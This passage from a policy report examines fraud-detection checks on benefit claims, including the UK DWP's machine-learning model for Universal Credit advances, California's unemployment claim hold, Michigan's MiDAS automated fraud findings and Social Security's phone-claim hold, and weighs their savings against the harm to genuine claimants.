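None of the three returns appears to include the full cost of courts and prisons, or the cost to people outside government. Patients spent time on more than 400,000 complaints about Gold Rush. A cancer supply shop in Tennessee received so many calls meant for a suspect company with a similar name that it posted instructions for reporting insurance fraud. Groups of doctors and hospitals that earn federal bonuses for keeping costs down feared losing millions of dollars because the false catheter bills made their patients look expensive.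 CMS later changed its rules to protect them from the catheter claims, but by mid-2025 they were reporting similar bills for knee braces and skin substitutes.

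## Universal Credit advances in the United Kingdom: scoring claims before payment

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to pick out suspicious requests for benefit advances before it pays them. The requests the model flags are fraudulent about three times as often as randomly selected ones. But the model saved less than £5 million in three years, and it flags some older claimants and non-UK nationals more than twice as often as the groups DWP compares them with. Advances account for no more than about 1 percent of overpayments in Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. DWP finds most of the other overpayments only after it has paid, if it finds them at all.

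### Why advances attract fraud

New claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. Someone who can't wait can ask for an advance. This is a loan of up to the estimated first payment, and DWP deducts it from later payments. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official transparency record for the fraud model. DWP usually pays on the day of the request unless a check raises a concern. A fraudster can therefore collect an advance before the first full assessment and then abandon the claim, leaving no later payments to deduct the loan from.

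Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, traces fraud in advances to the period after DWP began taking applications for them online. By the end of 2019, the department had identified 97,780 suspected cases. Assuming £1,000 or £1,500 per advance, it estimated a possible loss of £98 million to £147 million. Both assumed amounts are well above today's average advance, so the estimate may be too high, although fraudsters have good reason to invent circumstances that bring a bigger payment.

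In a heavily redacted data protection assessment of the model, DWP wrote that before the pandemic a caseworker had to see every claimant face to face, and that fraud rose when those meetings stopped. The meetings can't have prevented all fraud, since DWP had already found many suspected cases by 2019. The model and other automated checks have since replaced the rule that everyone attend in person.

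Forged paperwork has supported much larger thefts from Universal Credit as a whole. In May 2024 a London court sentenced five Bulgarian nationals over false claims worth £53.9 million, made between October 2016 and May 2021. They had used forged tenancy agreements, payslips and letters from employers, landlords and doctors. They received sentences of three to eight years, and recovery of the money was left to confiscation proceedings. The scheme ended 18 months before ChatGPT came out, so today's AI chatbots played no part.

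### How the model scores a request

The model is a supervised binary classifier that sorts new requests into those with a high risk of fraud and all the others. DWP trained it on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be fraudulent or genuine. If investigators had tended to suspect one kind of claimant, the model could learn the same bias. DWP listed this in its data protection assessment and said that it had tested the model to reduce the risk.

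When someone requests an advance, the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model, which calculates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a certain threshold, DWP holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The caseworker does not see the score or learn that the model flagged the case. DWP also sends caseworkers some requests that the model rated low risk, so that they don't treat a referral as a sign of guilt.

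The claimant may have to find extra evidence. When a caseworker approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, the same as for requests held by DWP's other fraud checks. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out any genuine claimants whom a caseworker wrongly refused. Those claimants can appeal or ask again, and a refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

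Trendall reports that DWP withheld information from 17 fields of the transparency record on the grounds that it could help fraudsters, so outsiders can't tell which details raise a claimant's score. The published parts describe the inputs as claim characteristics and do not mention documents or generative AI. A model like this could flag a false claim even if the forged payslip supporting it were perfect. But the caseworker might then ask for that payslip as evidence, and would probably have to check it with the employer or tax office to spot the forgery.

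### What the model has saved

DWP compares the model's results with a random sample of requests. In 2024–25 caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in the sample, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the transparency record. DWP describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group, which would make the comparison fair. If half the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed two.

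The assessment does not give the share of flagged requests that were fraudulent. If fraud is rare, most flagged requests could be genuine even when fraud is three times as common among them as among randomly selected requests.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, put the savings at a small £4.4 million from 2022–23 to 2024–25. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, DWP said caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests after the model flagged them. That is about 2,300 a year, or one for every 600 advances paid in 2024–25.

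DWP also credits the model with helping to cut advance fraud by more than half since the National Audit Office first reported on the problem in 2020. DWP estimated losses from fraud and error in advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at zero to £60 million in 2024–25. The National Audit Office says the model came into use in May 2022 (Trendall says 2021), just after the first of those years ended, so other controls probably achieved the earlier part of the fall. The two ranges also overlap so much that the later fall could be due to chance. In its letter, DWP acknowledges that its controls as a whole prevented far more fraud than the model did directly.

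It is hard to judge whether the model saves more than it costs. DWP told the auditors that it could not separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analytics, which received £73 million in dedicated funding over the same three years. In April 2026 Trendall reported that the cost was still unknown and that DWP had not clarified whether the savings exceeded it. Trendall expected the department to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness that year, and DWP wrote to the committee about the assessment in July (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). Savings of about £1.5 million a year would cover only a small team of data scientists and caseworkers.

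### Who gets flagged

The fairness assessment covers requests made in 2024–25. DWP compared groups by how often the model flagged them and how often those flags were right. It counted a flag as right if a caseworker refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often the flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
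| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct only 0.58 times as often, so their requests were more than 2.8 times as likely to be held up and then approved. The figure of 49 for people over 65 is less reliable because they made only 0.1 percent of the requests. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit unless they have a younger partner or have moved from an older benefit.

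The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, but caseworkers refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups, so its flags were about equally accurate for both. But a genuine request from a non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be delayed.

DWP considers a result good if a group's two figures are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples pass this test because both of theirs are below 1, but the model's flags were correct only about a quarter as often for couples as for single people. That is nearly as poor as the result for people over 65, which DWP did count as a problem. The test does not account for the size of the difference, so it can miss a serious fault.

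The analysis also covers only one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. DWP could test age, but too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. It has no results for race, sex or disability, and the question about illness does not match the legal definition of disability.

### The department's defense and its critics

DWP concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model. It argues mainly that a person makes every decision, that delays are short, and that demanding evidence from everyone instead would burden all genuine claimants. It also argues that a higher flagging rate does not mean a group is more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and their claims may resemble genuine ones from that group.

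This last argument could explain the result for non-UK nationals, if fraudsters often pose as foreign citizens, but not why the model was wrong more often about older people. DWP accepted that for some groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise "questions about the proportionality of that tool". This objection is strong because DWP defends the model partly on how well it works. Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The National Audit Office noted that the groups the model flags too often bear more of the burden of finding extra evidence.

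The charity Public Law Project goes further than the published figures in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, stating that the system discriminated against older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities. An unequal flagging rate alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, and in 2024–25 the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others. An internal analysis from February 2024 also found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

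DWP at first refused to publish that analysis, saying publication would weaken the model. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee said it was still concerned about the effect on vulnerable people and asked to see the results. DWP briefed the committee privately in June and published its newer assessment in July. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, has since argued that the government is "doomed to fail in this area" without public trust in such tools.

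The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026 without further action. DWP had shown it classified information that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That rules out the most direct kind of bias, but a model can still flag one nationality more often if it uses other details that tend to differ between nationalities.

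### Correcting claims after payment

When the National Audit Office reported in October 2025, the advances model was the only machine learning model DWP regularly used. The biggest losses came from sources other than advances. In 2024–25 DWP overpaid about £1.6 billion in Universal Credit because claimants, mainly self-employed people, did not fully declare their earnings. Undeclared partners accounted for another £1.2 billion and undeclared savings for £0.9 billion.

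DWP has been developing a model for each of these problems since 2022–23, and a fourth to help staff review existing claims. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, warns that the new models also have significant potential for discrimination.

The main effort so far has been Targeted Case Review, a program that checks claims already being paid. Simple rules pick out claims that look likely to be wrong. The claimant then has two weeks to send evidence, such as bank statements, and may lose payments if they miss the deadline. A reviewer goes through the evidence and interviews the claimant by phone.

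From August 2022 to March 2025, reviewers checked 1.15 million claims. DWP spent about £358 million on the program and estimates that it saved £581 million, so each review cost about £310 and saved about £500. By then, the program had saved 11 percent more than DWP expected, but only 4 percent of the £13.6 billion DWP wants it to save by March 2030.

Reviewers found errors in 20 percent of the claims they checked in 2024–25, while DWP had expected 24 percent. DWP also found errors in 24 percent of a random sample that year. The lower rate among reviewed claims does not show that targeting did worse than random selection, because DWP counts any error of 10p or more in the random sample, while reviewers look for larger ones. DWP should compare the two rates using the same minimum error.

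Correcting payments late places a burden on claimants. About four in five of those reviewed had to go through the process even though their payments were right. People who had been overpaid may owe a debt that grew for months before anyone noticed. The typical one-day delay to an advance is a much smaller burden, although it falls on people who need money urgently.

The government has set aside £6.7 billion for DWP's work on fraud and error from 2020–21 to 2028–29, about half of it for the last three of those years. Over the three years to March 2025, Targeted Case Review received £447 million of this dedicated funding, about six times as much as data analytics. DWP also spends money on prevention from its ordinary budget, so these figures don't show the full balance between prevention and correction.

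DWP estimates that all its work against fraud and error saved £4.5 billion over those three years. It beat its target in both years that had one, with savings of £1.35 billion in 2023–24 and £2.0 billion in 2024–25. Part of the increase came from new assumptions that raised the estimated saving from each overpayment found in 2024–25. The totals also rely on estimates of how long overpayments would have continued undetected.

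The National Audit Office concluded that preventing overpayments is the best way to get value for money, and it supported DWP's plan to do more of this. DWP has tested asking self-employed claimants for receipts. It is also developing a way for claimants to let it see their bank balance, and has started periodically asking people to confirm their circumstances. DWP's computer systems make prevention harder because they don't show staff everything the department holds about a claimant in one place. In 2025–26 DWP overpaid £62 million by failing to take account of other benefits, some of which it was paying itself.

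### Overpayments in 2025–26

DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2 percent of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). It attributed £6.8 billion to fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion to officials' mistakes. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects the claimant intended to deceive. This is a much looser standard than that of GAO in the United States, which requires a court ruling.

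The overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.7 to 8.5 percent, the lowest since the benefit's full rollout. Western (2026), the minister responsible, noted that this was also below the official forecast of 9.1 percent. The amount overpaid still rose, from £6.35 billion to £6.72 billion, because spending on the benefit grew. The estimated rate comes from a sample of about 4,000 claims and has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way, so some of the fall could be due to chance.

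DWP wants to cut overpayments across all benefits to 2.8 percent by 2028–29. The Public Accounts Committee thinks this target is not ambitious enough, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Successive heads of the National Audit Office have refused to approve DWP's accounts without reservations for 38 years in a row, using a threshold of 1 percent. The current head now thinks a rate below 1 percent is unfeasible without redesigning benefits or paying for much more intensive checks, and may raise the threshold.

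The strongest UK evidence for checking claims before payment comes from the pandemic. In 2020, DWP relaxed its checks on identity, households and rent to pay a surge of new claimants quickly. The *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, compares people who joined Universal Credit in the first year of the pandemic with existing claimants. In 2020–21, DWP overpaid 25.8 percent of its spending on the new group and 9.8 percent of its spending on existing claimants.

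A different mix of claimants explains only about a tenth of the rise in the overall rate. Overpayments were more than twice as common in the new group, whether claimants were unemployed, in work or not expected to look for work. The Office for Budget Responsibility therefore thinks the relaxed checks were the main cause, though economic hardship may also have made some people more willing to cheat.

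DWP reviewed about 600,000 of these claims in 2021. It closed about 8 percent and corrected overpayments on another 4 percent. By 2025–26, the overpayment rate for the pandemic group had fallen to 8.9 percent, close to the rate for everyone else. Meanwhile, the number of fraud and error staff had grown from 4,700 to 15,000.

These findings changed the official forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility used to assume that people's underlying tendency to commit fraud would rise by 5 percent a year, partly because online claims and social media made fraud easier. It has dropped that assumption because the rise was concentrated among people who started claiming during the pandemic.

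Measured Universal Credit fraud has therefore not surged since generative AI became widely available. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not prove that AI has had no effect. DWP measures fraud by interviewing claimants by phone and asking for documents, so a good enough forgery could lead it to count a false claim as correct. More staff could also have offset an increase in attempted fraud.

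### How much comes back

The Office for Budget Responsibility's figures for 2024–25 show where the money is lost:

| | All benefits | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated overpayments | £9.4 billion | £6.2 billion |
| Overpayments identified | £1.9 billion | £1.4 billion |
| Money recovered | £1.3 billion | £0.5 billion |
| Recovered, as a share of estimated overpayments | 14% | 8% |
| Recovered, as a share of identified overpayments | 68% | 36% |

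These recovery rates are rough, because much of the money recovered in one year was overpaid in earlier years. Universal Credit's rates are lower partly because it is a newer benefit and debts take a long time to collect. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects DWP to write off about a quarter of the Universal Credit overpayments it tries to recover. If DWP recovers the rest and keeps identifying overpayments at the 2024–25 rate, it will eventually get back about a sixth of what it overpays.

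That is far better than in the US, where states recovered roughly 1 percent of the estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits. But the UK figures include honest mistakes, and many of the people who owe money still receive benefits that DWP can reduce. Collecting from a criminal who used a false name to get an advance is much harder. As in the US, most of the loss comes from overpayments that nobody identifies.

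### New powers over bank accounts

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which Parliament passed in late 2025, gives DWP new ways to find overpayments and collect debts. DWP can require banks to help check whether people receiving certain benefits still qualify, for example by identifying those with too much in savings. It can collect debts directly from the bank accounts of people who no longer receive benefits or a regular wage. It can also ask a court to ban persistent non-payers from driving.

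The bank checks were due to start in 2026. DWP's impact assessment for the bill gave very different values for the main powers over ten years:

| Power | Ten years assessed | Estimated net value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Bank eligibility checks | 2024–25 to 2033–34 | £2 billion |
| Wider powers to demand information in criminal investigations | 2025–26 to 2034–35 | £13.8 million |
| Entry, search and seizure | 2027–28 to 2036–37 | –£21.8 million |
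| Debt recovery and enforcement | 2025–26 to 2034–35 | –£124.5 million |

The periods are for planning, not start dates, since the first began before the bill existed. Nearly all the expected value comes from the bank checks. The debt powers, which include direct deductions and driving bans, have a negative value, probably because this kind of assessment treats a repayment as money moving from one person to another. The powers could still bring in money for the government and deter people from ignoring their debts.

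Groups that spoke to the National Audit Office feared that the powers would harm people with complicated lives who struggle to respond to official demands, and would catch people who had made mistakes rather than fraudsters. The government added safeguards after an earlier version of the bank checks failed to become law in 2024. The law now limits more tightly what banks can share, and requires a code of practice and reviews by an independent person. The UK's data protection regulator welcomed these changes but wanted the code to make clearer that banks should share only the minimum information necessary.

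The checks should be good at finding hidden savings, because they use the bank's own records. But savings accounted for only 16 percent of Universal Credit overpayments in 2025–26, and a bank balance is little help in finding an undeclared partner. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects the checks to reduce fraud and error by £0.3 billion in 2030–31, compared with £3.2 billion from Targeted Case Review.

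The bank checks also mostly find overpayments after they have begun, because they cover accounts that already receive benefits. DWP hopes to find them early, before claimants build up large debts, but someone who takes a single advance and disappears would probably have emptied the account by then. DWP is considering asking new claimants to share their bank balance when they apply, which could catch undeclared savings before the first payment. Sharing would be voluntary, though, so people with undeclared savings could refuse.

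## When checks stop genuine claims: California, Michigan and Social Security

Checks that stop fraudsters also stop some honest people. California halted about 1.1 million unemployment claims around the end of 2020, and at least 600,000 turned out to be genuine. Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and later withdrew 70 percent of the findings it reviewed. In 2025 Social Security held telephone claims for up to three days to look for fraud and found almost none.

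California had no quick way to release genuine claims, Michigan let software accuse people of fraud without human review, and Social Security delayed whole groups of claimants over a type of fraud that proved rare. None of these cases involved AI-made applications, but an agency that tightens its checks because of AI could make any of the same mistakes.

### California's hold

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) was already delaying many genuine claims before it halted the 1.1 million. It sent about 40 percent of applications for manual review, often because of incomplete information or a minor discrepancy. Staff could process about 2,000 claims a day, but in early summer 2020 they were receiving 24,000 a day. By September, 1.7 million claims were waiting. A team the governor had set up found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they reviewed closely, according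 to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

That fall EDD started using ID.me, which compares an applicant's picture with an identity document. EDD had already accepted nearly 10 million claims without this check, so in December it hired Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, to score them for signs of fraud. EDD stopped payments on the 1.1 million claims Pondera flagged, without warning the claimants. They had to verify their identity through ID.me or lose their claims permanently. ABC10 reported that the Legislative Analyst's Office complained that EDD had not made clear what information it used to choose the claims.

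Many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve. EDD initially suspended 1.4 million claims and told 1.1 million people to verify their identity. Seven weeks later, on February 18, 2021, many had not done so, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*:

| Status | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
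| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

EDD eventually confirmed at least 600,000 claims as genuine, so about 190,000 genuine claimants had not passed the check after seven weeks. Some may not have hurried because their benefits had run out. For those who still depended on the money, restarting payments took several weeks, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). The average state benefit was about $330 a week, so a four-week gap would have left a typical household $1,320 short.

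At least 55 percent of the halted claims were genuine, and these made up at least 6 percent of all the genuine claims that Pondera scored. Such error rates might be tolerable if people could prove within a day that their claims were genuine, but EDD had not prepared for so many people to verify at once.

EDD had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In September 2020 it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit cards but had no plan for unfreezing those that belonged to genuine claimants, according to the California State Auditor (2021). The auditor also found that EDD did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked.

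EDD later extended the verification deadline to 30 days. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought EDD should have given people notice and 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying them. In 2022 the office advised the legislature to reject funding for the Thomson Reuters software.

### Michigan's automated accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under financial pressure when it automated its fraud checks. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' wage reports and other records.

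MiDAS could take a case from suspicion to debt collection automatically. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it flagged a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case using logic trees (fixed sets of if-then rules), and started collecting the money. If a claimant did not return the questionnaire, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, MiDAS made a finding of fraud.

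Most of the errors the agency later explained came from how it handled wages. It had quarterly wage totals, but claimants reported their work weekly, so it spread each total evenly across the weeks of the quarter. For example, a hypothetical worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, the $6,000 comes to about $460 a week, so this honest claimant appears to have hidden income while on benefits.

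According to Justia's summary of a federal appeals ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS automatically found fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week in a quarter in which they had earned some. The court was considering the plaintiffs' allegations at an early stage of the case, but the agency's own review supports them. Wage averaging accounted for 72 percent of the findings reversed in the first half of that review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

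The state eventually reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had charged a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. They involved 49,910 people, according to MIRS News Service:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The more widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, of which the agency reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The 85 percent figure is better because it covers all the computer-only cases in the final review.

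Even so, a reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of pay, which the agency often had trouble getting. The 70 percent is therefore the share of accusations the agency could not support, and probably includes some real fraud.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for benefits he had received and for misleading the agency. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It accepted only in September 2015, nearly ten months after accusing him, that he had been entitled to the benefits, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's ruling in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

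Another claimant, Vela, missed the chance to respond because the agency had sent the notice to the wrong address. The agency demanded more than $25,000 and took money from his wages, and he worked 12-hour days to make up the lost pay, according to Michigan Public (2022). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff had warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Labor Department official told the agency that every fraud finding required a full investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make the decision. The agency's director disagreed with this reading of the rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo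 v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

Getting the money back took much longer. The state announced $20.8 million in refunds in August 2017. Bauserman had sued in 2015, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. Three months later, the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

According to Bridge Michigan, more than 3,000 people qualified for a share of the settlement, which works out to an average of at most about $6,700 each. They were a small fraction of the people accused. An earlier court ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first collected money before March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

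In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favor of two agency supervisors. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that these procedures were inadequate. The ruling protected the supervisors from having to pay damages, but the court did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional.

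### Social Security's telephone check

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer file benefit claims by phone. It soon reversed that decision and chose instead to check phone claims for fraud. The agency expected it might flag 70,000 of the 4.5 million phone claims it received each year, or about 1.6 percent, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). The agency mentioned "fraud risk indicators" in its announcement but did not list them.

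The check started on April 14. Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days while the software ran, and people it flagged had to prove their identity at an office. The agency soon exempted disability claims after employees objected, but kept the check for retirement and survivor claims.

The software flagged less than 1 percent of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent and rated two as highly likely to be fraud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). In an internal memo, *Strengthening Identity Assurance*, the agency's deputy commissioner for operations, Evangelista (2025), put the number at zero and wrote that the hold had "produced no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud".

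These numbers cover only fraud that the software detected, so they do not prove that phone claims were almost free of fraud. But they gave the agency little reason to keep delaying so many people. Evangelista reported that the hold had reduced offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25 percent, during a record surge in new claims. That does not mean that the average claim took 25 percent longer.

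The agency dropped the hold in mid-May, about five weeks after introducing it. It kept the software but planned to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). Claims flagged after a decision would go to a specialist unit. Social Security corrected its mistake much faster than Michigan did, probably in part because it counted the results from the start.

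### People who don't respond

Agencies often treat a claimant's failure to respond as a sign of fraud. EDD counted claims in its regular unemployment program as fraudulent if the claimant did not confirm their identity when asked, and estimated $1.3 billion in suspected fraud partly on this basis. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million. Some genuine claimants had run out of benefits and had no reason to respond, and others had given up after trying to send documents.

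Social Security made a similar argument about its separate checks on requests to change bank details. In about four weeks, it flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers after phone requests failed a security measure. The agency estimated that the checks had saved $19.9 million. Up to 72 percent of the people affected did not try again, which a spokesperson called "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate". However, a pensioner who failed the check might also give up and keep the old bank account.

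Michigan's review is the best evidence that people who don't contest a fraud finding may not have committed fraud. Everyone in it had failed to appeal a fraud penalty, yet the state reversed 70 percent of the findings. One reason people didn't appeal is that they didn't know they had been accused. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in the Bauserman case, missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. By the time he wrote to appeal, he owed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest.

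As with the flagged student aid applicants, an agency could learn more by contacting a random sample of the people who did not respond. Until it does, it should report nonrespondents separately from confirmed fraud.

### Why rare fraud causes many false alarms

When forgeries are rare, most of a document detector's warnings are wrong, and the same problem affects checks on whole claims. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims and has a check that catches 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the results depend on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent:

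| | If 2% of claims are fraudulent | If 0.2% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Genuine claims flagged | 4,900 | 4,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 3.5% |

When 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, nearly three-quarters of the people the check flags are honest. When only 0.2 percent are fraudulent, an equally accurate check flags a group that is more than 96 percent honest. A caseworker who hears that the check is "90 percent accurate" could easily assume that most of the people it flags have committed fraud.

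A similar confusion helped lead to Social Security's phone policy. In March 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40 percent of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. According to the agency, 40 percent was actually the share of its direct deposit fraud that was associated with phone calls.

The share of fraud committed by phone is very different from the share of phone changes that are fraudulent. Suppose there were 500 fraudulent changes in a year, 200 of them made by phone. Phone changes would account for 40 percent of the fraud. But if honest people also made 250,000 changes by phone that year, less than 0.1 percent of all phone changes would be fraudulent.

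### When a check is worth it

An agency can decide whether to use a check by comparing the fraud it would stop with the harm and cost it would cause. For each claim, the check pays when:

p·d·[L(1−r) + K] > (1−p)·f·H + C

The left side is the expected saving. It multiplies the chance that a claim is fraudulent and that the check catches it by the money the agency would otherwise have lost for good, plus the cost of pursuing it. The right side is the expected harm to genuine claimants plus the cost of running the check. The values below are invented:

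| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of claims that are fraudulent | 2% or 0.2% |
| d | Share of fraudulent claims the check catches | 90% |
| L | Loss per fraudulent claim | $5,000 |
| r | Share of the loss the agency would recover later | 10% |
| K | Cost of pursuing a fraudulent claim after payment | $500 |
| f | Share of genuine claims wrongly flagged | 5% |
| H | Harm from wrongly delaying a genuine claim | $400 |
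| C | Cost of checking one claim | $10 |

Stopping one fraudulent claim saves $5,000, made up of $4,500 that the agency would never have recovered and $500 in costs. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, the check saves an average of $90 per claim and costs about $30, so it is worth using. At 0.2 percent, it saves only $9 per claim, which is less than it costs.

The break-even point is a fraud rate of about 0.66 percent, or one claim in 150. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraud probably accounts for less than 1 percent of claims in California's regular unemployment program. A check with these values might or might not be worth using there, so the unemployment agency would need a good estimate of the fraud rate before adopting it.

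California's manual reviews found one fraud per 500 claims. With the same invented values, each $5,000 saved would have come with about $200,000 of harm to the other 499 claimants. Even if the staff had worked for free, the reviews would have been worthwhile only if each delay did less than about $10 of harm.

The case against California's mass hold is less clear. Stopping the 67,000 known or suspected frauds would have saved $335 million at $5,000 each. Delaying 600,000 genuine claimants would have done $240 million of harm, and checking 10 million claims would have cost another $100 million. On these numbers the hold roughly broke even. It would have done much better if many of the people who never responded were fraudsters, but worse if the state had already paid out most of the money on many of the fraudulent claims. Giving people notice and a quick way to verify their identity could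 have avoided much of the harm while keeping the check.

For Social Security, even the cost of checking would have been too high. Checking 110,000 claims at $10 each would cost $1.1 million, so two frauds would have to cost $550,000 each to justify it. A false retirement claim can pay out for years, but few would reach that amount.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't count deterrence. Some fraudsters won't apply if they expect a check, so a check that catches nobody could still prevent fraud. In California, false claims for self-employed workers fell sharply after the state stopped automatically backdating claims, which had allowed a first payment of several thousand dollars. Claims kept falling after the state introduced ID.me, but the changes came so close together that it is hard to tell how much ID.me contributed.

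Hardship is also difficult to average. A three-week delay may be a nuisance for someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone without any. Some genuine claimants give up and lose the whole benefit. With the invented values and a 2 percent fraud rate, the check stops being worthwhile if the average harm from a wrongful delay exceeds about $1,630.

A check can also pass the test on average while repeatedly stopping the same kinds of people, as the UK's model did with older claimants. An agency should therefore calculate the false positive rate for each large group and limit how much higher it can be for any one group.

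The formula also assumes that only flagged claimants suffer delays. A hold on everyone, like Social Security's, adds to the cost of every claim, as do slower payments like those Minnesota imposed on its care providers. And the agency saves the $500 for pursuing a fraudster only if it would have pursued the case, which it often would not.

The fraud rate is usually the hardest value to find. An agency can estimate it by running a new check for a few weeks without delaying anyone's claim, then investigating the flagged claims and a random sample of the others. Social Security could have used this method to learn how little fraud its software would find, without holding 110,000 claims.

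### Reducing the harm

**Tiered checks** let most people through quickly and save the demanding steps for claims that look risky. Social Security moved in this direction when it narrowed its software, but has not published results from the new version. In California, ID.me let EDD process more claims automatically. The service also raised privacy concerns, because the company's chief executive admitted it had compared people's faces with large databases without telling its clients. The Legislative Analyst's Office advised the state to look for alternatives.

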